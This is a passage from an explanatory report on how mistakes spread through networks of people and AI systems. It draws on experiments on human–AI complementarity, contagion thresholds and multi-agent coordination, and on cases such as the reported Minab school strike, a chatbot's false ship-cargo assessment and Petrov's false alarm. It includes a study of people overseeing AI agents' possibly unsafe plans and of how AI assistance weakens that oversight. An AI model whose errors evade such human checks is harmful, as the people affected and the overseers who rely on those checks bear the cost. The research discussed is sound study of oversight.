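People also had time to learn. In the rooms with 15 agents, the share of people who took the emptier road rose from 62% in the early rounds to 95% in the last ten. Drivers in a single evacuation would not get this practice, nor would people caught in a sudden fall in share prices when trading programs sell together.

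### When people and AI make different mistakes

If people and AI make mistakes on different cases, a human check can be more useful than a check by another model. Medical diagnosis provides good evidence of this. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases. When a model's top five diagnoses did not include the correct one, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. Two models were also more likely than a model and a physician to share a wrong first choice.

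Adding one physician's diagnoses improved every model's results, although most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may make fewer errors for physicians to correct. The written cases may also be harder than those in ordinary practice.

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to use such differences. A person and an AI system decide independently, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. On six sets of past decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and geopolitical forecasts, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

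This could suit urgent work, because a second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree. If each is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and they err independently, they disagree in 18% of cases. But the procedure can't catch an error that both make. With 30% of errors shared, about 3.5% of all decisions would be wrong without triggering a tiebreak, compared with 1% if errors were independent.

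Human and AI errors overlap. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between them in forecasting and a weaker one in predicting the results of social-science studies. Changing the models' instructions did not reliably remove the overlap. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on most sets of questions, cases where only the AI was right far outnumbered cases where only people were right. People can catch some of the AI's errors on such tasks, but they will often be wrong when they overrule it.

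*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on oversight. The study collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people, using their most common answer, were right 62.5% of the time without help, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, the group was right and the model was wrong. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78%.

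In practice, nobody knows in advance which side is correct. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the two answers, mostly based on each side's confidence. On average, even the best rules did no better than the more accurate side alone. Their results show that people have useful information the model lacks, but how to extract it is still unsolved.

### Losing the independent first judgement

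A deadline can remove much of this benefit if it leaves people no time to form their own view. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while groups that first saw a list of possible answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6%. With a second form of help, in which a Gemini model filled in parts of the task, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

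Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the list and 64.5% with the other form of help, because the assisted groups did better when the models were right. The researchers did not assign people to these conditions in a way that establishes cause, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a randomised test with trainee teachers at one Chinese university. They chose how to respond to classroom situations, with advice that was misleading half the time. When the advice was misleading, those who recorded their own answer before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer. When the advice was good, they did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

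The experiment did not vary the time available, so it doesn't show how a deadline would change this advantage.

The confirmation tree would lose part of its value in the same way. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no decisions. If the person catches 36.7% of those errors, as Shi and colleagues' unaided groups did, 6.3% of all decisions are wrong and never reach a tiebreak. If the person catches only 20.6%, as the assisted groups did, that share rises to 7.9%. The person would also disagree with the AI less often, so the procedure would look faster and more reliable while letting more errors through.

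## How errors spread through groups of people and AI

People and AI systems also pick up mistaken beliefs from each other by paying attention to what those around them believe and do, which researchers call contagion. Contagion can work differently in a mixed group than in a team of only AI agents, because people and AI systems may need different amounts of encouragement from their neighbours before they accept a claim.

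### Two models of contagion

In simple contagion, each contact with a node that holds a belief has a fixed chance of passing it on. The adoption model for AI agents works this way. In the threshold model, which the sociologist Duncan Watts applied to networks, a node adopts a belief once the share of its neighbours who hold it reaches the node's threshold. The effect of one more believer therefore depends on how many neighbours already believe, as *Efficient message passing for cascade size distributions* explains. Watts called a node vulnerable if it needs only one convinced neighbour, according to *Local cascades induced global contagion*. A node with k neighbours is vulnerable if its threshold is above zero but no higher than 1/k.

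Suppose ten ambulance crews work around a ring road, and each exchanges messages with the two nearest crews on each side. One crew wrongly believes that a bridge is closed. The others believe such a report only if at least two of their four neighbours repeat it, a threshold of 0.5. Each neighbour of the mistaken crew hears the report from only one of its four neighbours, so no other crew believes it.

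Now suppose one of those neighbours lets an AI agent plan its routes, and the agent accepts a closure that a single neighbour reports (a threshold of 0.25). The agent repeats the false report, so one or two nearby crews hear it twice and believe it too, and the error keeps spreading. It reaches all ten crews after five rounds if the agent works for a crew right next to the mistaken one, and after six if it works for a crew two places away. The human crews still waited for a second report, but all the reports they heard came from the same mistake.

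Whether the error spreads also depends on the agent's position. If the agent works for one of the five crews that have no contact with the mistaken crew, it never receives the report and the error spreads no further. If AI agents replace randomly chosen crews among the other nine, the chance that everyone comes to believe the error is 44% with one agent, 72% with two and 88% with three.

Under simple contagion, the chance that an error spreads does not jump from 0% to 100% in this way. If each of the first crew's four neighbours has a 10% chance of picking up the error, there is a 34% chance that it spreads beyond that crew. If one of the four is an agent with a 40% chance of picking it up, the chance of spread rises to 56%.

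The error spreads easily around the ring because neighbouring crews share many of their contacts. In a large network where contacts rarely overlap, a single mistake can spread widely only if easily convinced nodes form a large connected cluster, according to *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion*. If the network is sparse and random and every node has the same threshold, such a cluster forms when the threshold is below 1 divided by the average number of neighbours, according to *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion*.

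In simple contagion, each extra contact is therefore another chance for a node to pick up the error. But in the threshold model, extra contacts can protect a node, because one mistaken neighbour is then a smaller share of its neighbours.

### Do AI systems adopt more easily than people?

In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) estimated thresholds for people and five language models. They used existing data from 277 people who had chosen between energy policies and 284 who had chosen between messaging apps. Each option came with a list of features and the percentage of peers who already supported or used it. The researchers then gave the models the same kinds of choices and told each model to answer as a particular participant, described by traits such as age, education and income.

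They calculated a threshold for each person or model and each option:

threshold = (value of changing nothing − value of the option itself) / weight given to other people's choices

Someone can have a low threshold because they like the option or because they care a lot about what others do. All five models had lower average thresholds than people in both experiments, partly because the models gave more weight to others' choices. People's thresholds clustered at both extremes, so some people would adopt readily and others would hardly ever adopt. The models' thresholds were mostly low, which left fewer holdouts to stop the spread.

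Feng and colleagues then placed these thresholds in 18 real friendship networks from American schools, with 25 to 1,877 students each. They raised the share of AI nodes from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points and ran 155,520 simulations. Adoption rose with the share of AI nodes. With 20% of nodes running on GPT-3.5, policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in an all-human network, and 2.22 times as many nodes switched to a new app.

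GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the newer ones also had lower thresholds than people. A bigger limitation is that people and AI systems never influenced each other in this study. The simulations assume that people respond to an AI neighbour exactly as they would to a human one. The study also looked at the spread of support for a policy or use of an app, rather than the spread of errors. AI nodes would make an error spread further if they accept false claims as readily as popular apps, but the study did not test this.

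### Conventions and opinions in mixed groups

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI agents interacted. Each group had 24 members, who all saw the same abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the members were paired at random, and each described the shape in a sentence. Partners then saw each other's sentences and earned more if the two were similar. The table shows how similar the group's descriptions were in the last round (1 would mean identical).

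| Share of AI agents | People in the group | Similarity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

Agreement did not always increase with the share of agents. A few agents seemed to help the group settle on the people's way of describing the shape. At intermediate shares, people and agents favoured different descriptions. When agents made up 75% of the group, it settled on their wording, which listed triangles and squares where people had seen something like a sitting rabbit.

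This differs from the steady rise in Feng and colleagues' simulations, most likely because those simulations followed one option at a time. When people and AI systems start with different beliefs, a larger share of AI can stop either belief from taking over until one side clearly outnumbers the other.

At lower shares of AI, people were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they thought was an AI. This reluctance disappeared when the share of AI was 75%, even though people in that group agreed less with the final description than people in the 12.5% group did. This suggests that people may go along with a majority made up mostly of AI without being convinced.

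The evidence is thin, however, because there was only one group at each share, and the 75% group had only six people. The statistical tests probably overstate how certain the pattern is, because they compared individuals who had been influencing each other for 40 rounds. The model also matters, since similarity at 33.3% was 0.73 with a weaker model instead of 0.53. No description of the shape was right or wrong, so the experiment tracked the spread of a convention rather than an error.

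Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, studied opinions on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. They filled a five-by-five grid with opposing statements. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the statements at that position and the ones next to it, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and reworded it. The human-only grid used 200 people, and the mixed grid used 100 people and 100 turns by the Grok model. The researchers also ran an AI-only grid 21 times.

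They scored each statement as −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarisation as the variance of these scores. It ended at 0.45 in the human-only grid, 0.20 in the mixed grid and an average of 0.36 in the AI-only grids. These results are weak evidence that mixing people and AI brings opinions together, because the human-only and mixed grids each ran only once. The margin of error on the AI-only average implies that single AI-only runs typically differed from that average by about 0.3. If the other grids vary as much, the gap of 0.25 between the human-only and mixed grids could easily be chance.

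Lower polarisation also does not imply accuracy, because a group that agreed on a false claim would have zero polarisation. In the mixed grid, statements denying the link with disease disappeared, but the researchers did not score whether the remaining statements were correct.

### When the shared belief is wrong

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied measurable errors in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*. In their model, people take turns judging whether a news story is true. Each person has a private impression and sees all earlier judgements and the same AI verdict as everyone else.

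Suppose each person would be right 70% of the time alone and considers the AI slightly less reliable than that. If the first person agrees with the AI, their two judgments together outweigh the judgment of each person who follows, so everyone accepts the AI's verdict. If the first two people both disagree with the AI, everyone after them rejects its verdict. If the first disagrees and the second agrees, the group is back where it started. The AI's verdict can therefore win with one supporter, but overturning it takes two people in a row who disagree.

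If a private impression is correct with probability q, the group overturns a wrong verdict with probability q² / (1 − q + q²), which is 62% here. It also overturns 11% of correct verdicts. These are the catch rate c and the fresh-error rate f for the whole sequence of people, treated as a single node. By the break-even rule f / (c + f), the group improves on the AI only if the AI is wrong more than about 15.5% of the time.

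If people instead think the AI is at least as reliable as they are, the first person follows it whatever their own impression, and so does everyone after them. The group therefore never corrects the AI. If a hundred people agree with the AI, their agreement adds no evidence beyond its verdict, although an outsider could easily mistake it for a hundred separate confirmations.

Lu and colleagues compared the model with an earlier experiment in which groups of 11 people made 480 sequences of such judgements. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people alone were right 51.5%. In the groups that gave a first answer before seeing the AI's verdict, the average person weighted that verdict about half as much as their own impression, but as much as three or four earlier judgements by other people. Some people trusted the AI more than themselves, which is enough to start an immediate cascade in the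 model.

When the AI was wrong, the groups that saw its verdict reached the right answer well under half the time. Groups without AI were right about 54% of the time. This is the clearest evidence here that an AI error can spread through people. People would still have been wrong to ignore the AI, because it was right far more often than they were. A perfectly rational person in this experiment would have given the AI's verdict as much weight as the judgements of about 18 other people.

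### When a little randomness helps

AI nodes can also help a group recover from a shared failure. For *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people for 230 sessions of a colouring game. Each of the 20 nodes in a network had to choose one of three colours so that no two neighbours matched. Players saw only their own neighbours, had five minutes and earned more if the group finished sooner.

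Groups often got stuck when two neighbours had the same colour but no single player could help by changing colour. To get unstuck, someone first had to make a choice that was worse locally. In most sessions, the researchers replaced three of the people with simple programs (bots) that chose the best colour for their own position. Some of the bots instead picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put the bots at the best-connected nodes, the least-connected nodes or random ones.

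Bots helped only when they were placed at the best-connected nodes and acted randomly 10% of the time. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 for people alone, and the median time fell from 232 seconds to 103. Bots with no randomness left groups stuck for longer, while those with 30% disrupted the whole network. The 10% bots also helped people who had no direct contact with them.

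This was the only one of nine combinations that clearly beat people alone, at p = 0.015. A strict correction for nine comparisons would make that result inconclusive, although an overall test did find differences between the conditions. The idea also works only if mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. A player can change colour again a second later, but a dispatcher can't safely experiment by sending an ambulance to a random address.

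*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports a follow-up with 1,024 people in 64 networks, in which bots changed who was connected to whom. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game. Changing connections worked better than other uses of bots, such as adding them as players.

Later work with language models suggests that variety among agents helps. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), giving each of nine agents a different number raised the jobs completed from 6.0 to 7.25 out of eight with one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 with another, but had no effect with a third. In the two-road game, Ezaki and colleagues also tried warning only some of the agents. With 20 agents, the average trip took 71 minutes if none got the warning, 65 if five did and 95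 if all did.

People may supply some of this variety. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) found that AI agents did better in mixed groups than in AI-only groups, while people did about equally well with or without AI agents. None of these later experiments repeats the colouring game with language models, so it is unclear whether the 2017 result applies to these models.

The bots were influential because they occupied the best-connected nodes, but the same position would help an error spread. Hemmatian and colleagues review research on human groups and describe a well-replicated finding that connected groups reliably reach agreement, but that the agreement is a good guide to the truth only when influence is spread widely enough.

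### One agent per person or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent coordinating for all users with separate agents, one for each user, that could message each other. The comparison covered 77 scenarios, with up to five models, in which users' requests competed for something limited, such as a computing budget or a doctor's calendar. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would react.

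The table gives results for two Claude models. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the routine patient who lost the slot got a new one. The other rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible.

| Task | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
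| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent patients | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Part of the problem was inaction. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, the facts that made a case urgent were sometimes spread across several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book these patients, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. Opus 5 teams booked more patients successfully when their agents could not message each other (81% against 70%), probably because they could still share information through patient notes.

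In another set of scenarios, agents placed a joint food order or booked a trip. One user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In at least 94% of completed runs, the request went to the agent placing the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns met the request, compared with 46% for reruns of the same cases without the rule.

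Separate agents can do better than a single agent. In the clinic, clear instructions raised the Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the single agent. The teams were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. A single agent's mistakes also reach everyone, as a hub's usually do, and these scores don't capture that weakness.

### What a shortage of time might change

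None of these experiments varied how much time people or agents had. Several had time limits, but the limits were the same for every group.

| Study | What spread or was at stake | Could the outcome be measurably wrong? | Time conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Support for a policy, use of an app | No | Simulation without a clock |
| Chen and colleagues | Description of a shape | No | 60 seconds suggested per round |
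| Gaubert and colleagues | Opinion about red meat | Not scored | One-minute display before rewording |
| Lu and colleagues | Judgement of a news story | Yes | Not part of the analysis |
| Shirado and Christakis | Choice of colour | Yes, unresolved conflicts | Five minutes, with more pay for speed |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Choice of road | Yes, longer trips | Timed choices |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Use of a shared resource | Yes, lost value or missed patients | Deadlines in simulated time |

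The effect of haste on the spread of errors is therefore inferred from the models and from experiments on individuals. People under a timer tend to give AI advice more weight, and they may also need fewer colleagues to confirm a report before acting on it. If haste makes every crew in the ring of ambulance crews believe the first report it hears, the error reaches all ten crews in three rounds instead of five or six, even without an AI agent.

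A deadline also limits the number of rounds. If the crews must act after two rounds, the error has reached nine of them when everyone is hurried, but three or four when only one AI agent accepts a single report. A short deadline can therefore contain an error that spreads slowly, but does little against one that spreads fast. If AI nodes exchange messages faster than people do, they may also fit more rounds into the same time.

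Haste may also lead people to see the AI's verdict before they form their own view. In the data that Lu and colleagues analysed, people who saw the verdict before forming an impression gave it about as much weight as six other people's judgements, compared with about three and a half for those who saw it afterwards. If a deadline leaves no time for a first impression, the group is less likely to learn of the private doubts that would allow it to overturn a wrong verdict.

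## When corrections do not reach the decision

Sometimes a person in the network knows that a belief is wrong, but the correction never reaches whoever makes the decision. Suppose an ambulance crew drives across a bridge that the shared log lists as closed. The crew types "bridge open" into its vehicle log, but the route planner doesn't read vehicle logs, so other crews keep taking a longer route.

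For a correction to change a decision, someone has to notice the error, the correction has to arrive before the time budget runs out, and the decision-maker has to act on it. The catch rate is therefore a product:

c = (chance that someone notices) × (chance that the correction arrives in time) × (chance that the decision-maker acts on it)

If crews notice 90% of wrong closures, but only 10% of their notes reach the planner in time, the network corrects at most 9% of these errors. Noticing every wrong closure would raise that maximum to only 10%, whereas connecting the two logs could raise it to 90%.

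An error can also survive because each person or AI assumes that another has checked for it. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of errors. Adding an equally good reviewer whose misses are unrelated would raise the total to 84%. But if both rely on each other and each catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, less than one reviewer working alone. The second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than about 37% of errors (1 − √(1 − 0.6)).

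### The strike on the school in Minab

Both problems seem to have contributed to one of the deadliest American mistakes in decades. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media put the deaths at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

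The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Most of what follows therefore comes from officials, usually unnamed, who spoke to journalists.

The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR report, says satellite images show that a wall separating the school from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. An outdoor play area was visible by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). American target data still listed the building as military.

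In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. The Pentagon's more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

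The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall and the play area were already there, so their age alone would not explain the mistake. To correct it, somebody also had to recognise what the images showed and change the label.

### A shortage of time after years of delay

The military had about ten years after the wall went up to correct the record, and almost seven after the analyst's note, so time was short only at the end. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises a CNN report from July, describes analysts under intense pressure to update thousands of targets for the start of the war. They began with moving targets that US forces would probably strike first and with sites that threatened those forces directly. Fixed sites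 had lower priority, and nobody updated the record for the base beside the school, although that record was more than ten years old.

The base had probably been a low priority for years. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the target database, had historically focused on Iran's missiles rather than its navy.

This order of work made some sense, because the recorded position of a mobile missile launcher can be wrong within hours. But small risks add up over a long list of old records. If 1 military site in 1,000 became civilian each year, a list of 1,000 sites would wrongly include about one civilian site after a year and about ten after ten years. The true rate is unknown, and not every record was so old. But O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24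 hours. At that scale, even a very low error rate per target could mean several wrong strikes in a day.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

The database did show automatic warnings that some of its intelligence was years out of date and needed rechecking. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved strike lists anyway, to "speed things up", in Harici's account. Two of them said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

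The analyst's note was specific but never reached the commanders. The database warnings did reach them, but apparently indicated only that a record was old, not that the building might have become a school. If hundreds of records carried the same warning, commanders had little reason to single out this one, and rechecking them all would have delayed the attack. The number of targets with such warnings is not public. Commanders would probably have found a note about new walls and a play area harder to dismiss, which is a good reason to link such notes to the database.

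Other checks could have caught the mistake. American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. According to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether anyone started the vetting.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article, describes the usual review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers look over the targets and, if something seems odd, ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. But a reviewer had little reason to suspect this site without that comparison. The detailed comparison therefore depended on a less thorough check first finding something odd. If, for example, reviewers suspect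 10% of wrong labels and the software catches 95% of those, the two steps together catch only 9.5% of wrong labels.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by 90%. According to Michigan Public, these teams helped plan strikes and draw up "no strike" lists that included schools. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was left with one such specialist, down from ten, according to CNN. A larger team might have found the school, because it would have started by asking where civilians were rather than whether an existing label looked right, but this is a guess. The cuts did not end all of this work, since military commands paid for some analysts out of their own budgets.

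The information was not hard to find. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

### Was AI to blame?

The US military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can also list and rank targets, and propose which unit should attack them and with what weapons. Maven had included Anthropic's Claude model since late 2024.

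In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found a chain of errors that led to the strike on a school in Iran. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), the errors included outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI. A Chinese account, ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence on possible targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

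If both accounts are right, staff were relying on a check that the supplier did not consider its job. This would be an error of omission caused by automation bias. It is unclear how this fits with CNN's report that the database did show warnings. The staff who expected Maven to flag old data may not have been the commanders who saw the warnings, or Maven may not have displayed the database's warnings.

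Others blame people. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said the base would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list that the US had compiled over decades. Analysts missed the changes in the images, or failed to add what they knew to the database. According to Klare, officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". A July letter from Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) also refers to preselected lists of targets.

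EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. This doesn't contradict the Semafor account, because Maven could have recommended a site that people had mislabelled years earlier. If so, the single-node equation would treat the label as an error the AI node received, not one it introduced. The question about AI would then be why neither Maven nor its users caught the error.

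AI may also have contributed by speeding up the work. According to Albergotti, Maven cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Still, commanders chose the pace, and nobody has shown that they would have spared the site on a slower schedule. More planning time might have made no difference if the label had stayed the same.

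The evidence that AI created the error is therefore weak. The evidence that staff trusted Maven too much is stronger, because it reportedly comes from the Pentagon's own investigators, but it is still second-hand. Albergotti's article appeared six months before those findings, so its sources may not have known about them.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can read far more information than people can. But a model given only the target database would have no more evidence than a person that the label was wrong.

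David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believes a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, a person who approves a target using the same outdated record adds little protection. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI system mistook a school for a military site is too narrow, because AI is one part of a larger system of people, data and procedures. That seems right for Minab, where most of the reported failures were in how those parts worked together.

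### A false report about a Chinese ship

Another error from the same war got almost as far, but officials caught it. CNN reported it in September, citing four people familiar with the episode. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

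The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. It "almost started a war", according to one of CNN's sources. Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to stop the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely. They called off the operation after finding that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

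The standard format probably helped the error to spread, because readers of an intelligence report expect that an analyst has already weighed the sources. Similarly, in the planted-error experiments with AI agents, false claims spread much further when researchers disguised them as legitimate.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that poor analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. She adds that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

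CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying, and it is not clear what prompted the officials to look again. A routine check might work next time, but if one person happened to have doubts, the outcome was partly luck. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* gives some reason to worry that it was luck, since CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no common rules for catching them.

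### Petrov and the false missile alarm

The best-known case of a person stopping a machine's error dates from 1983, when a Soviet computer system reported what looked like an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, believed the alarm was false and chose not to report an attack to his superiors. He was right, and Keating notes that people sometimes credit him with saving the world.

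Petrov later explained that the computer had shown only five missiles, and that he expected a real first strike to involve many more. Such doubts can be reasonable even about a good system. Suppose a real attack comes on 1 night in 100,000 and the system always detects it, but also raises a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Only about 1 alarm in 100 is then real. If just one real attack in ten would begin with so few missiles, and every false alarm shows that few, the chance that this alarm is real falls to about 1 in 1,000.

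These numbers are invented, and Petrov had no such figures. But he did know something about how a war would start that did not come from the computer. The discretion that let him stop a false alarm would also have let him stop a true one, so his success does not prove that people in his position will usually be right.

| Case | Initial error | Who had better information | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
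| Minab | Old military label | An analyst, in 2019 | The note never reached commanders |
| Chinese ship | Chatbot's conclusion about the cargo | Officials who reread the intelligence | They halted the operation |
| Soviet alarm | Computer's report of a launch | The duty officer | He did not report an attack |

Petrov's doubts were effective because the alarm had to go through him, and he could stop it by doing nothing. The analyst in 2019 was in the opposite position, because the building stayed on the target list until someone removed it.

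The officials in the ship case had to intervene too, but they had several advantages. They could apparently look at the original intelligence, not just the finished report. They were dealing with one ship, and a mistake could have led to a conflict with China, so a second look was clearly worth the time. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets that day. The officials could also call the aircraft back until the boarding began, whereas a missile strike leaves little or no time to reconsider.

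These three cases cannot show how often people catch such errors. The Petrov and ship cases became news because someone intervened at the last moment, and the Minab case because so many people died. Errors that people catch early, or that do less visible harm, rarely become public.

### When the lesson does not arrive

After an accident, the network needs another kind of correction: telling the people who make the next decisions what went wrong. The military found this out quickly after Minab. One source told CNN that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened and that it was "obviously old info", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

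But the lesson may not have reached many people. Cohen's sources said that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used it. They also said that nobody had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official, however, told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and that the two could not run at the same time. CENTCOM received the investigators' findings in April. The official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and involved many possible mistakes.

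Even when people learn about a failure, they may correct the wrong thing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, one adviser suggested how many aircraft should defend and the other how many should attack, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. Each player completed six games of up to seven minutes each.

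The timing of the defence mattered most. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them all immediately. The timing of the attack mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking later, even when they left their defence unchanged. They were much less likely to do this after a good game (p = 0.002 for the difference).

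Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of the process. Players see a loss only after a series of linked decisions, so they can't easily tell which one caused it. Holding back the attack is an intuitive response because it keeps aircraft in reserve, but it did not correct the more damaging mistake.

The experiment is suggestive, but it doesn't show that delay or the number of advisers caused the problem. No comparison group had immediate feedback or a single adviser, and a running score was on the screen throughout. The researchers also inferred blame from what players changed instead of asking them. A hard game was always followed by an easier one or by the end of the session, so some players may have changed their attack because the new opponent was weaker.

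The delay in the Minab case was far longer, about ten years from the building's change of use to the strike. People who look for the cause in the final hours will naturally focus on Maven or on the commanders who approved the target. They will probably propose different repairs from people who look further back and find the old label and the unconnected note.

The changes reported so far mostly concern the final stage. According to Keating, Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that CENTCOM tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Some staff had reportedly assumed that Maven already did similar checks.

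How much these upgrades help depends on which data the new checks use. Checking the same database again would return the same label. Some targeting experts suggest automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder, which would add information from outside the military's records. Connecting the tools that analysts use for their notes would address the 2019 failure more directly. With either change, a commander in a hurry could still override the warning.

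## Automated loops that outrun people

The military had years to correct the record of the school in Minab, but when automated systems react to each other's output, an error can go through many rounds before anyone notices it.

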